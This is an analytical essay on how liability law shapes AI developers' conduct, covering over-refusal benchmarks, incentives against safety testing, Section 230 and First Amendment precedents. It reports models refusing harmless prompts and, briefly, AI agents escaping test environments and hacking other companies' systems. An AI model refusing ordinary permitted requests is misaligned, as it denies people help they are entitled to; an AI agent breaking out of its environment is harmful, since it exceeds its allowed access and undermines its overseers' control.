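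Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) described the update as part of an effort to limit OpenAI's liability, but noted that ChatGPT would still draft a contract if asked. OpenAI had made users responsible for how they used the advice but had not withheld any of it. Gringras says American courts tend to disregard such disclaimers, so this may not protect the company for long. If courts disregard this one, refusal will become a more attractive way to avoid claims.

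### Are models refusing more?

Benchmarks for over-refusal use harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), for instance, introduced a set of 580 prompts that pairs a question about strangling a tangled mess of Christmas lights with one about strangling a person. In August 2026, Jordan ran several older and newer benchmarks on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

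| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Refused by the model, lowest to highest of six models | Blocked by a filter for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 1.2% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3–1.7% | 0% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5–5.7% | 3.3% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2–11.9% | 10.1% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 13.0% |

Models now rarely make the simple mistakes that XSTest and OKTest were designed to catch, but they still refuse many harder prompts. Newer models may refuse fewer of them. An August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini refused 25.9% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol refused 9.9%. Part of that difference could be because GPT-5 mini is a small model.

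Simple over-refusal became rare while lawsuits against AI developers increased. It might have fallen faster without the lawsuits, but liability did not stop developers from reducing it.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight biomedical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. On two sets of medical questions, refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors. Fear of lawsuits from patients should produce more refusals about treatment, so concern about biological weapons seems a better explanation. By contrast, *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no outright refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers to medical questions, even though some questions were potentially hazardous.

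A model that refuses more often is not necessarily safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a healthcare robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Models that refused more harmless instructions were not noticeably better at refusing harmful ones. A developer that made its model refuse more often could therefore make it less useful without preventing the injuries that lead to lawsuits.

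### Separating liability from other causes

If liability were the main cause of refusals, models from developers in the same country should refuse at fairly similar rates. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about designing proteins, and refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, though the estimate is imprecise. American and Asian models did not clearly differ in how often they refused the harmless prompts.

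This suggests that a company's policies matter more than where it is based, but it is weaker evidence about liability, because an Asian company with American users can also face claims in American courts. AI judges classified 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals as based on safety policy, but that does not show why Anthropic adopted the policy. It could have been following its lawyers' advice, its own views about biological weapons, or both.

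Comparing versions of the same model is more informative. Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from its rate on the most sensitive ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the sensitive prompts, so it must have refused more of the harmless ones. American liability law was much the same for each version, so a change in Anthropic's safeguards is the likelier cause.

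A famous lawsuit is a poor test of liability's effect because it also brings bad publicity and attention from regulators. If ChatGPT became more cautious about self-harm after *Raine*, the reason could be liability, publicity or regulatory pressure. A little-noticed change in the law would be a better test.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may offer a way to test whether liability makes AI models refuse too much. The directive covers harm to people but not purely financial losses, so researchers could compare a chatbot's answers to medical and tax questions from European and American accounts. Doctors and tax advisers would first choose questions that a chatbot should answer. Suppose that after the directive took effect, refusals of the medical questions rose from 4% to 9% in Europe and from 4% to 6% in the United States, a difference of 3 percentage points. If refusals of the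 tax questions rose by 1 point more in Europe than in the United States, something other than the directive was probably making European answers more cautious. Subtracting that point would leave 2 points as the estimated effect of liability, provided that no new European rule on medical AI took effect at the same time.

The test would detect country-specific filters better than refusal training, and it should include chatbots released or substantially updated after the directive takes effect. A state that reduced liability for medical answers would provide an even better test, because bad publicity and new regulation can also make a developer more cautious but are unlikely to make its chatbot answer more medical questions.

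## Whether liability discourages firms from looking for risks

A developer can filter, retrain or withdraw a model only after somebody has found the danger. Often only the developer can find it, because outsiders usually can't test a model before its release or see how millions of people use it afterwards. If test results make lawsuits more expensive, a developer may test less, and the public would lose the precautions that those tests would have prompted.

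### What a test can cost

Suppose a company's tests show that its chatbot encourages extreme dieting in one in 500 conversations with teenagers about food. A girl who develops an eating disorder after such conversations could use the results to argue that the chatbot contributed to it. If the company released the chatbot without dealing with the problem, the results would also show that it knew, which could support punitive damages. Ramakrishnan points out that a company can present its testing as proof of reasonable care, but that the same records give the plaintiff's lawyers more to attack. A company with one worrying result may therefore prefer not to investigate further. Fear of bad publicity is a similar reason not to, even if nobody sues.

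To see how large the effect could be, suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hazard that would cause $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the hazard, and a $10 million fix would remove 80% of the harm. The developer expects to pay for 30% of any harm that occurs.

| Developer's choice | Expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost | Developer's expected cost if the test record multiplies damages by five |
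|---|---|---|---|
| No test and no fix | $20 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Fix without testing | $14 million | $11.2 million | $11.2 million |
| Test, then fix any hazard | $7 million | $4.2 million | $9 million |

Testing gains society $13 million but gains the developer only $1.8 million, because most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people who recover no damages. After the fix, a hazardous model still causes $20 million of harm, for which the developer would normally pay $6 million. If the record raises that payment to $30 million, the developer's expected cost if it tests is 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 30) = $9 million. The developer doesn't test, because this is $3 million more than its expected cost without testing.

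With these numbers, the developer stops testing if the record would multiply damages by more than 2.5. A multiple of five seems high for a developer that found a hazard and promptly spent $10 million on it, because that developer did not disregard the risk. That multiple is more realistic for a developer that finds a hazard it can't fix and releases the model anyway.

If courts treated failure to test as negligence, and a developer that had not tested therefore paid for more than 45% of the harm, its expected cost would exceed $9 million. Testing would then be cheaper, even with the fivefold damages.

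### Chemicals that nobody tested

The best-known argument that liability discourages testing concerns chemicals. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and concluded that "it is only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance." People who sued over a disease such as cancer needed scientific evidence that the chemical could cause it, but neither they nor government programmes were likely to do the research. A manufacturer could therefore generally avoid liability by doing no research, whereas testing might reveal a long-term risk and supply the evidence for a ruinous number of claims. Courts did not reliably protect manufacturers from those claims, even if their testing had been exemplary.

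The 80% figure doesn't show how much of the ignorance was due to liability. Wagner also blamed markets and regulators, and a manufacturer that nobody could sue would still save money by not testing. She noted that apparently nobody had used data or a systematic review of court cases to study how liability rules affect testing for harms that take years to appear.

Her argument is also weaker for injuries that appear soon after exposure and for rare diseases linked to one substance, because victims can prove the cause more easily. The suits over suicides resemble these exceptions, since a family can often read the conversations that came just before the death. Ignorance would protect a developer better against a claim that years of talking to a companion chatbot had left somebody isolated, because isolation has many causes and the company may hold the only usage records that could distinguish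 between them.

Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. No one runs such experiments. But a developer could simulate three million conversations with a chatbot. If none produced a particular dangerous answer, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures would be

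(1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 5%

Testing a chatbot in three million simulated conversations would cost $30,000 at one cent per conversation. Simulated users may behave differently from real ones, and testing an unsafe chatbot on suicidal teenagers would be unethical. Even so, a court could reasonably expect a chatbot developer to do more testing than a chemical manufacturer whose experiment would require six million animals.

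In 1994 the law professor Jennifer Arlen described a related problem in companies that police their own employees. Monitoring prevents some crimes, but it also helps the government detect others and fine the company for them. Suppose employees commit ten crimes a year, and the government detects 20% of them and fines the company $10 million for each one it detects. The company's expected fines are $20 million a year. If monitoring cuts the number of crimes to seven but raises the detection rate to 40%, expected fines rise to $28 million. Monitoring then adds $8 million a year to the company's expected fines, and doubling the fine for each crime would increase that to $16 million.

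Arlen has since argued that a company's liability should depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself, according to *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026). Wagner similarly wants liability rules to make companies investigate harms they have deliberately avoided learning about (*When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, 2022).

### How jurors react to a risk analysis

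A company that finds a risk must decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, and a jury may hold that analysis against it. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. Viscusi (2000) argues in *Corporate Risk Analysis* that the award arose partly because the company had explicitly analysed fire risks and the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a six-year-old died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. A new latch part would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases may compare the 50 cents with one child's life, when they should compare the total cost across all vehicles with all the injuries the change would prevent.

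Viscusi tested how a company's risk analysis affects punitive damages, using almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident. In some versions the company had analysed the risk, and the kind of analysis varied. He reports in the published abstract that even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, but in the discussion paper's abstract he reports that such analyses made them more frequent.

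Companies that placed a higher value on life received larger penalties. Suppose a safety improvement would cost $40 million and save four lives, which is $10 million per life. One company values a life at $3 million and another at $9 million, so both reject the improvement. Viscusi's results suggest that jurors would punish the second company more, even though it cares more about safety, because they use its $9 million figure as a starting point for the award. An AI developer deciding whether to delay a model for more safety work could face the same problem if it wrote down how many injuries it expected the delay to prevent.

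The psychologist Robert MacCoun accepts the finding but doubts Viscusi's explanation that hindsight bias caused it. Every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight could not explain why they treated the companies differently. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun suggests that many people may object to trading off lives against money, which would be harder to correct than a mistake about probabilities. He also argues that a mock trial can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials.

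*Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) is more critical of the wider research on punitive damages by Viscusi and several colleagues, which Exxon largely funded. In one of their experiments, the trial description appears to have been only thirteen sentences long, and two of them gave the defendant's side. A fuller defence might have changed the awards, since Viscusi found in a later experiment that they varied with how the company's analysis was presented.

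Punitive damages are also rare. Vidmar and Mary Rose found that Florida's state courts awarded them about 23 times a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of those awards, or fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases.

The rarity of very large awards matters a lot in the testing example. If a test record increases damages tenfold one time in 20 and otherwise has no effect, it multiplies damages by only 1.45 on average, and the developer still gains about $1.3 million by testing. Testing loses money on average only if the chance of a tenfold award is above one in six. A cautious general counsel might still advise against a test that brought a small chance of a bankrupting award, and juries may punish AI companies more often than they punished manufacturers in the 1990s. But a few famous verdicts are weak evidence that the average company loses money by studying its risks.

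### Would strict liability help?

If juries punish companies for what they knew, holding companies liable regardless of what they knew might encourage them to learn more. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) uses an economic model to show that this rule, strict liability, gives a company the right incentive to learn about a risk. In the testing example, a developer that paid for all the harm would gain $13 million by testing, the same amount as society.

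Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work in practice. Evidence that a company behaved badly would still lead to punitive damages and probably to larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both, but he thinks that would have a serious drawback, because compensation alone may be too low to make companies careful. He also thinks strict liability could make the problem worse. A company whose tests help a victim prove causation can still win a negligence case by showing that it took reasonable care, but strict liability removes that defence, so evidence of causation is more damaging.

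The table applies both arguments to the testing example, leaving out punitive damages.

| Rule and assumption | Share of harm paid without a test | Share of remaining harm paid after a test and fix | Developer's gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability; every victim can prove the cause | 100% | 100% | $13 million |
| Strict liability; the test does not change what victims can prove | 30% | 30% | $1.8 million |
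| Strict liability; the test lets every victim prove the cause | 30% | 100% | −$1 million |
| Negligence; courts consider it careless not to test | 30% | 0% | $3 million |
| Negligence; courts do not expect a test | 0% | 0% | −$3 million |

Shavell's result holds in the first row, where victims recover in full whether or not the company has tested. Ramakrishnan's argument concerns the third row, where victims recover more because of what the company learned from testing. Each is right about the incentives he describes, but they disagree about whether victims can prove their claims without the company's own evidence.

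Negligence doesn't always solve the problem either. In the last row, the developer owes nothing if it skips the test, so testing only adds to its costs. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence discourages investigation more than strict liability does in one respect and less in another. A company's knowledge also matters more in a negligence case, because the plaintiff has to show that the company was careless.

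How a developer releases a model can also determine what victims can prove. The developer can run the model on its own servers and log what customers do with it, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that let other people run it themselves. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a criminal who uses an openly released model for a cyberattack. Without the developer's logs, the victims may be unable to show which model the criminal used.

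Suppose the hosted version of a model would lead to $20 million of harm from cyberattacks, and logs would let victims trace 60% of it to the developer. The open version would lead to $50 million of harm, but victims could trace only 10%. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $12 million for the hosted version and $5 million for the open one. Choosing the open version would therefore save the developer $7 million in expected liability, even though it would lead to $30 million more harm.

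Under negligence, the hosted version would be cheaper for the developer if a court considered the hosted release careful and the open one careless, because the developer would owe nothing for the first and $5 million for the second. But a court might decide that the benefits of open release justified the added risk, and $5 million may be too little to deter a company that expects to profit from open release. If victims could trace 60% of the harm from either version, the hosted version would also be cheaper under strict liability, at $12 million compared with $30 million for the open one. Better ways to identify which model an attacker used would therefore remove much of Ramakrishnan's objection.

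A negligence rule also affects what the public learns, because plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have more reason to examine a company's internal decisions. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that their investigations have helped to start car recalls. He doesn't think this justifies making every victim prove carelessness in detail, since punitive damages already give plaintiffs a reason to look for it. With either incentive, plaintiffs can find only what the company has written down.

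### When injury reports become public

Medical devices provide unusually good evidence on whether public safety information leads to lawsuits. American manufacturers must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which puts most of these reports in a searchable public database. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency let manufacturers of about 100 kinds of device put many reports into a separate database that it kept from the public. That database, which a former head of the agency said he had not known about, received 5.8 million reports, compared with 8.2 million for the public one.

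Galasso and Luo found that a company was more likely to be sued over a device when the public database held more reports about it. Additional reports in the hidden database made no difference. The pattern remained when they excluded the first 12 kinds of device in the programme, whose problems lawyers might already have known about. Industry publications also describe plaintiffs' lawyers searching the FDA's public records for possible cases.

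The hidden reports may also have been less useful to lawyers because they probably described milder problems on average. The FDA did not let manufacturers use that database for deaths or for certain serious injuries. Galasso and Luo partly dealt with this by comparing companies that were likely to know about the programme with companies that were not. Their result is fairly strong evidence that publicity leads to lawsuits, but it doesn't show that fear of lawsuits makes companies report less. Device manufacturers had a legal duty to report. Galasso and Luo describe the effect of publicity on reporting as an open question, and mention that European regulators have collected similar reports without publishing them.

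Many of an AI developer's disclosures are voluntary, so publicity could discourage them more than it discourages required ones. But doctors who can see from public reports that a device is failing may stop using it, and a hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients would want similar information about the chatbot's failures. Injured people may also need the reports to discover that they have a valid claim, so some of the additional lawsuits that publicity brings could correct underdeterrence.

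### AI companies' own disclosures

Opponents of AI companies already use the companies' statements against them, as the eight states did with OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

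A developer might conclude that it should have disclosed less, but in the OpenAI case silence would not necessarily have prevented an investigation, because another company had been hacked and could have revealed the incident itself. Regulators may also treat a company more harshly for hiding such an incident. The Commission's plan is evidence about regulation more than liability, since the Commission would be enforcing rules rather than seeking compensation for victims.

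In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the complaint cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Because these warnings were public opinions about a whole technology rather than results from a company's tests, the suit could make executives more careful about what they say in public without giving them much reason to cancel a test.

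Other suits base allegations on companies' internal safety procedures. The complaint in *First County Bank* alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated". The plaintiffs would have found it harder to allege that Microsoft knew this if the board had not existed. But they accuse the companies of testing too little, and a developer that tested less would be more exposed to that accusation.

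Monitoring users creates a problem like the one Arlen described. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had not alerted the police, and the family of a wounded girl has sued. A company that never looked for violent conversations would have had no record of flagging the account, and so no decision to defend. Such suits could lead companies to monitor less, or to report many more users. If one in 10,000 flagged users went on to attack somebody, reporting every flagged user would send the police after 9,999 people who would not have attacked anyone for each one who would.

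Developers still test their models and publish many of the results. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* relies partly on a public safety scorecard for GPT-4o. While that suit was pending, the company also published a warning that another model could help novices create biological threats. A company concerned only with keeping damaging evidence from plaintiffs would probably not have published that warning.

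*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability. It cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good records could protect nuclear operators in court and help them get insurance. It also describes a 1932 ruling that running a tugboat without a working radio receiver was negligent, even though most tugboats didn't carry one. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for skipping a cheap and useful test, even if its competitors skipped it too.

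The examples from aviation and nuclear power are less convincing as evidence about voluntary testing. Aviation rules require software makers to keep detailed records, so a manufacturer can't gain by choosing not to create them. US law caps nuclear operators' liability, which limits what a damaging record can cost them. Good records also help a developer most when the tests went well. OpenAI can cite a test that GPT-4o passed, but a developer that released a model after a failed test would have more to fear from its records.

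Regulation could make developers test even when the results might hurt them. Ramakrishnan argues that manufacturers of cars, chemicals and consumer products test and disclose partly because regulators can punish them if they don't. He says AI developers face no comparable regime, which is somewhat too strong, since he also notes that California and New York now require the largest developers to adopt safety protocols. But a developer could comply with a general protocol and still avoid a particular test whose result it feared.

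Researchers can't tell from published results how often liability discourages firms from looking for risks, because nobody outside a company sees the tests it decided not to run. Independent testers could look for gaps by testing a model for many hazards and comparing their findings with the developer's. If the developer had missed mainly the hazards most likely to lead to lawsuits, fear of liability would be a plausible explanation, especially if those hazards were cheap to test for. Researchers could also check whether companies test more after the law changes to keep safety records out of court.

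## What the Section 230 debate shows about liability for speech

Websites faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when a company that looked for harmful posts could owe more in damages than one that did not. In two defamation cases, American courts gave companies this reason not to look, and Congress removed it in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

### A penalty for moderating

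In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a small news business sued over remarks in a newsletter that CompuServe, an early online service, carried but did not check. A federal court in New York compared CompuServe to a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know what the book said. CompuServe won because it neither knew nor had reason to know what the newsletter said.

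Its competitor Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families. It set rules for users, screened messages for offensive words and appointed people who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. A New York state court held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that Prodigy's content controls made it a publisher, with the same responsibility as a newspaper, even though users posted about 60,000 messages a day.

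Suppose users of a website write 1,000 defamatory posts a year, and each does $10,000 of harm. Moderators who cost $500,000 would remove 90% of the posts before they did any harm.

| Rule | Website's cost without moderators | Website's cost with moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for websites that moderate, as in the two cases | $0 | $1.5 million |
| No liability for users' posts, as under Section 230 | $0 | $0.5 million |
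| Negligence, if courts consider it careless not to moderate | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Strict liability for every defamatory post | $10 million | $1.5 million |

Moderation prevents $9 million of harm, but in the first row the website pays three times the cost of moderation alone, because it must also pay $1 million for the posts its moderators missed. An AI developer would face the same penalty if a court held that trying to train its model not to give dangerous answers made the developer liable for the ones it still gave.

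Under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A separate clause protects services that remove material in good faith. The law abolished the penalty for moderating but gave websites no legal reason to moderate, as the second row shows. A website will spend the $500,000 only if it gains at least that much in some other way, for example by keeping advertisers.

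### Liability on notice

As a compromise, Congress could have made a website liable for a harmful post once someone told it about the post. Kenneth Zeran asked for such a rule after an anonymous AOL user put his phone number in advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, but he received death threats. He complained to AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing, and he sued AOL for acting too slowly.

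In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 also ruled out liability for content a service had been notified about. The court reasoned that under such liability, a service would have to investigate each complaint quickly, and could avoid that work by deleting whatever anyone complained about. The court also thought services would monitor less if what they found could count as notice. The law would then reward ignorance, as Wagner described for chemicals.

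For example, suppose a dentist complains to a website about a patient's critical review. The review has a 2% chance of being defamatory, and if it is, the website would owe $50,000. The review earns the website $1 in advertising but is worth $3,000 to other patients. Leaving it up would cost the website an expected $1,000, so the website deletes it, even though the review does more good than harm. The website would keep the review only if the chance of defamation were below 1 in 50,000.

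Such deletions could deprive the public of accurate warnings about fraud. Stratton Oakmont's founders, for example, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. But the rule in *Zeran* can leave victims without a remedy. Nobody identified the person who posted the advertisements, so Zeran had no one else to sue.

### The exception for sex trafficking

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which narrowed Section 230 to allow certain claims over sex trafficking. The law also made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that their conduct contributed to sex trafficking.

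The classified ad site Craigslist closed its entire personals section within days of the Senate's vote on FOSTA, including ads from people who only wanted a date. Many commercial sex websites shut down or moved abroad, mainly to Europe, according to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021). By March 2021, however, prosecutors had brought only one case for an aggravated violation, and nobody had won damages under the section that created the new crime. Prosecutors already had success with older laws on racketeering and money laundering. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) also concludes that the law's practical effects were far greater than its legal ones.

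Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest website for buying and selling sex, five days before FOSTA became law, so GAO could not separate the effects of the law from those of the seizure. The seizure cannot explain Craigslist's decision, which came earlier.

After the seizure of Backpage, the FBI also became much less able to find victims and traffickers, partly because Backpage had generally answered legal requests, while websites abroad may not. Similarly, when Craigslist removed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, its users moved to Backpage.

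Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* reports that studies suggest FOSTA put sex workers at greater risk, because some lost the websites where they advertised and had to work on the street. These studies have the same timing problem, since sex workers lost Backpage and other websites within a few weeks. The effect on trafficking is even less certain. Federal trafficking cases fell, but they had been falling since 2015, and the figures measure prosecutions rather than the amount of trafficking.

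FOSTA is good evidence that a company may close a lawful service over a threat that the authorities rarely carry out. It is weaker evidence of how companies respond to ordinary damages, because FOSTA threatened operators with prison. Craigslist also lost little revenue by closing its personal ads, since it did not charge for them.

### What immunity leaves undone

Section 230 has also protected companies accused of ignoring serious harm. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after his former boyfriend impersonated him on the app and sent more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace. Herrick alleged that he and others had complained to Grindr about 100 times. A federal court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019. If Herrick's account was accurate, Grindr could have prevented a lot of harm by blocking one user, but the prospect of damages gave it no reason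 to do so.

Lawyers have since had more success suing over a product's design than over what its users post. TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* reports that a Los Angeles jury found the two companies liable for harming a young woman's mental health. The day before, a New Mexico jury found that Meta owed $375 million in a suit over children's safety. The young woman's lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters, and this approach helped them get around Section 230, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Half of the $6 million was punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million, Mealey's reported. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July, according to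 ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

The largest case ended in August, about a week into the trial, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Levy later put the figure at $18 billion. Meta had told the court that the states were demanding more than $1.4 trillion (Ars Technica, *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial*, 2026). In November, Snap settled with two teenagers during a second Los Angeles trial (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

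Meta also agreed to cap the time children spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, stop push notifications during school hours and check ages more reliably. It could have done these things years earlier, so the settlement supports the view that immunity gave Meta too little reason to act. But a company may accept a demand just to end a trial, and stricter age checks can keep adults from lawful speech.

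Courts have narrowed Section 230 in other ways. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in April that the statute does not bar claims about Instagram's design, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering California, held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case must therefore usually wait until the final judgment to appeal. More than 3,000 lawsuits can now continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026).

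In *Section 230*, Masnick and Beadon cover the decision for Techdirt, and Masnick argues that early dismissal was the most valuable part of the statute. He expects that without it, many websites will delete posts to avoid the cost of lawsuits they would win. He quotes a 2008 opinion in which a Ninth Circuit judge warned of "death by ten thousand duck-bites". DuPont's experience supports him, since the company won every implant trial and still left the market. But the ruling is narrower than his criticism suggests. Trial judges can still dismiss claims at the start, and the judge in the Meta cases had found that Section 230 barred some of the claims there.

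Some members of Congress want to end Section 230 altogether. On its campaign page *Bad Internet Bills*, Fight for the Future asks people to oppose efforts to sunset the statute. It was still in force at the start of December 2026.

### Whether Section 230 covers AI output

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that somebody else provided. A service that is responsible even "in part" for creating the information loses the protection, which is a serious problem for a developer whose model writes new sentences. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. These remarks do not bind courts, and a 2023 Senate bill that would have settled the question did not pass.

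*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) argues that whether Section 230 protects an AI system's output depends on how the system works. A company has a plausible claim to immunity if its system only pieces together quotations from websites, as Google does in its search results. The claim is weaker if the model composes its own answer. For example, ChatGPT once falsely stated that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets.

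In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Henderson points out that a developer also weakens its claim to Section 230 immunity when it trains a model to follow the developer's own preferences. He thinks the law might therefore encourage "a more hands-off approach to safety". That would recreate the penalty for moderation from *Stratton Oakmont*, but only if courts gave immunity to models without safety training. They might not, because a model without safety training that invented the accusation against Lemley would not be repeating anybody's post either. If courts denied immunity to both kinds of model, the developer would lose no legal protection by doing safety training.

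Character.AI did not raise Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss *Garcia*. Defendants normally raise every strong defence they have, so its lawyers probably thought this one was weak. OpenAI or anyone else could still try it. Henderson and colleagues oppose both general immunity and broad liability for AI developers, and want the law to encourage specific technical improvements.

### The First Amendment argument

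Character.AI relied instead on the First Amendment. The judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

The argument comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement that contained factual errors. The Supreme Court held that a state restricts speech when its courts award damages for it, even in a private lawsuit. It reasoned that fear of such awards would lead newspapers to withhold true statements as well as false ones. The Court therefore required public officials to prove that a newspaper knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

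Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, applies this reasoning to chatbots for FIRE, a free speech organisation. Developers cannot check every answer the way a newspaper can check every sentence before printing it, so Tone expects them to block whole subjects. He relies heavily on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Tone would treat general information from a chatbot the same way, or like advice from a stranger, which an adult can ignore.

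Tone is right about the incentive, because ChatGPT's blocked names show that a developer may suppress true statements along with false ones. His analogies are less convincing. The publisher in *Winter* did not write or edit the guide and could not know who was reading it, whereas a chatbot answers one person, who may have just described a plan for suicide. Tone also cites *Yania v. Bigan* on strangers, but that case concerned "an adult in full possession of all his mental faculties", which does not describe the 16-year-old in *Raine*.

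Tone accepts that courts may reach a different result when a chatbot coaches someone through a particular crime. He also thinks ordinary tort law is suited to the case of the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems, because they took actions rather than only supplying information. The First Amendment is therefore a much better argument against liability for a mistaken answer about mushrooms than against liability for the incidents that worry Weil and Ramakrishnan most.

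The rule in *Sullivan* would also need adapting. A newspaper can leave out a story it knows is false, but a developer may know from its tests that a model gives dangerous answers in one conversation in a million without knowing which ones. If that knowledge were enough for liability, a developer could protect itself by testing less. The Supreme Court reduced this problem for newspapers in 1989, when it held that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as recklessness. Courts could treat a developer that avoided an obvious test the same way.

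### When the developer's model writes the words

The lesson of *Stratton Oakmont*, that liability rules should not punish safety work, applies to AI developers almost unchanged, whether or not a human wrote the words. The case for immunity is much weaker for them. Section 230 lets a victim sue the person who wrote the post, though that person sometimes can't be found. When a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, there is usually no human author, so immunity for the developer would often leave the victim with nobody to sue.

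A developer also has more ways to prevent harm than a website does. It can retrain its model, and one improvement can change the answers every user gets, while a website can remove posts but cannot improve what millions of users write. Liability for AI output should therefore produce more safety work and less deletion than liability for users' posts would.

That difference is smaller for complaints about named people. A developer that receives a lawyer's letter about a false accusation can block the name at almost no cost, much as a website can delete a review. Retraining the model to be accurate about one person is harder and earns the developer very little. Blocking a name would not help a developer that learns its chatbot has encouraged a teenager to commit suicide. The developer could refuse every conversation about suicide, but that would turn away people who need help. It can also test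 whether a better answer works. Liability on notice would therefore probably cause more over-refusal in defamation cases than in cases about self-harm.

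## Penalties counted by the violation

Damages for a defamatory post or a physical injury depend at least roughly on the harm done, while per-violation penalties add up with each breach, regardless of harm. The total can therefore grow very quickly when one setting in a model causes the same breach in millions of conversations.

### One mistake, a million breaches

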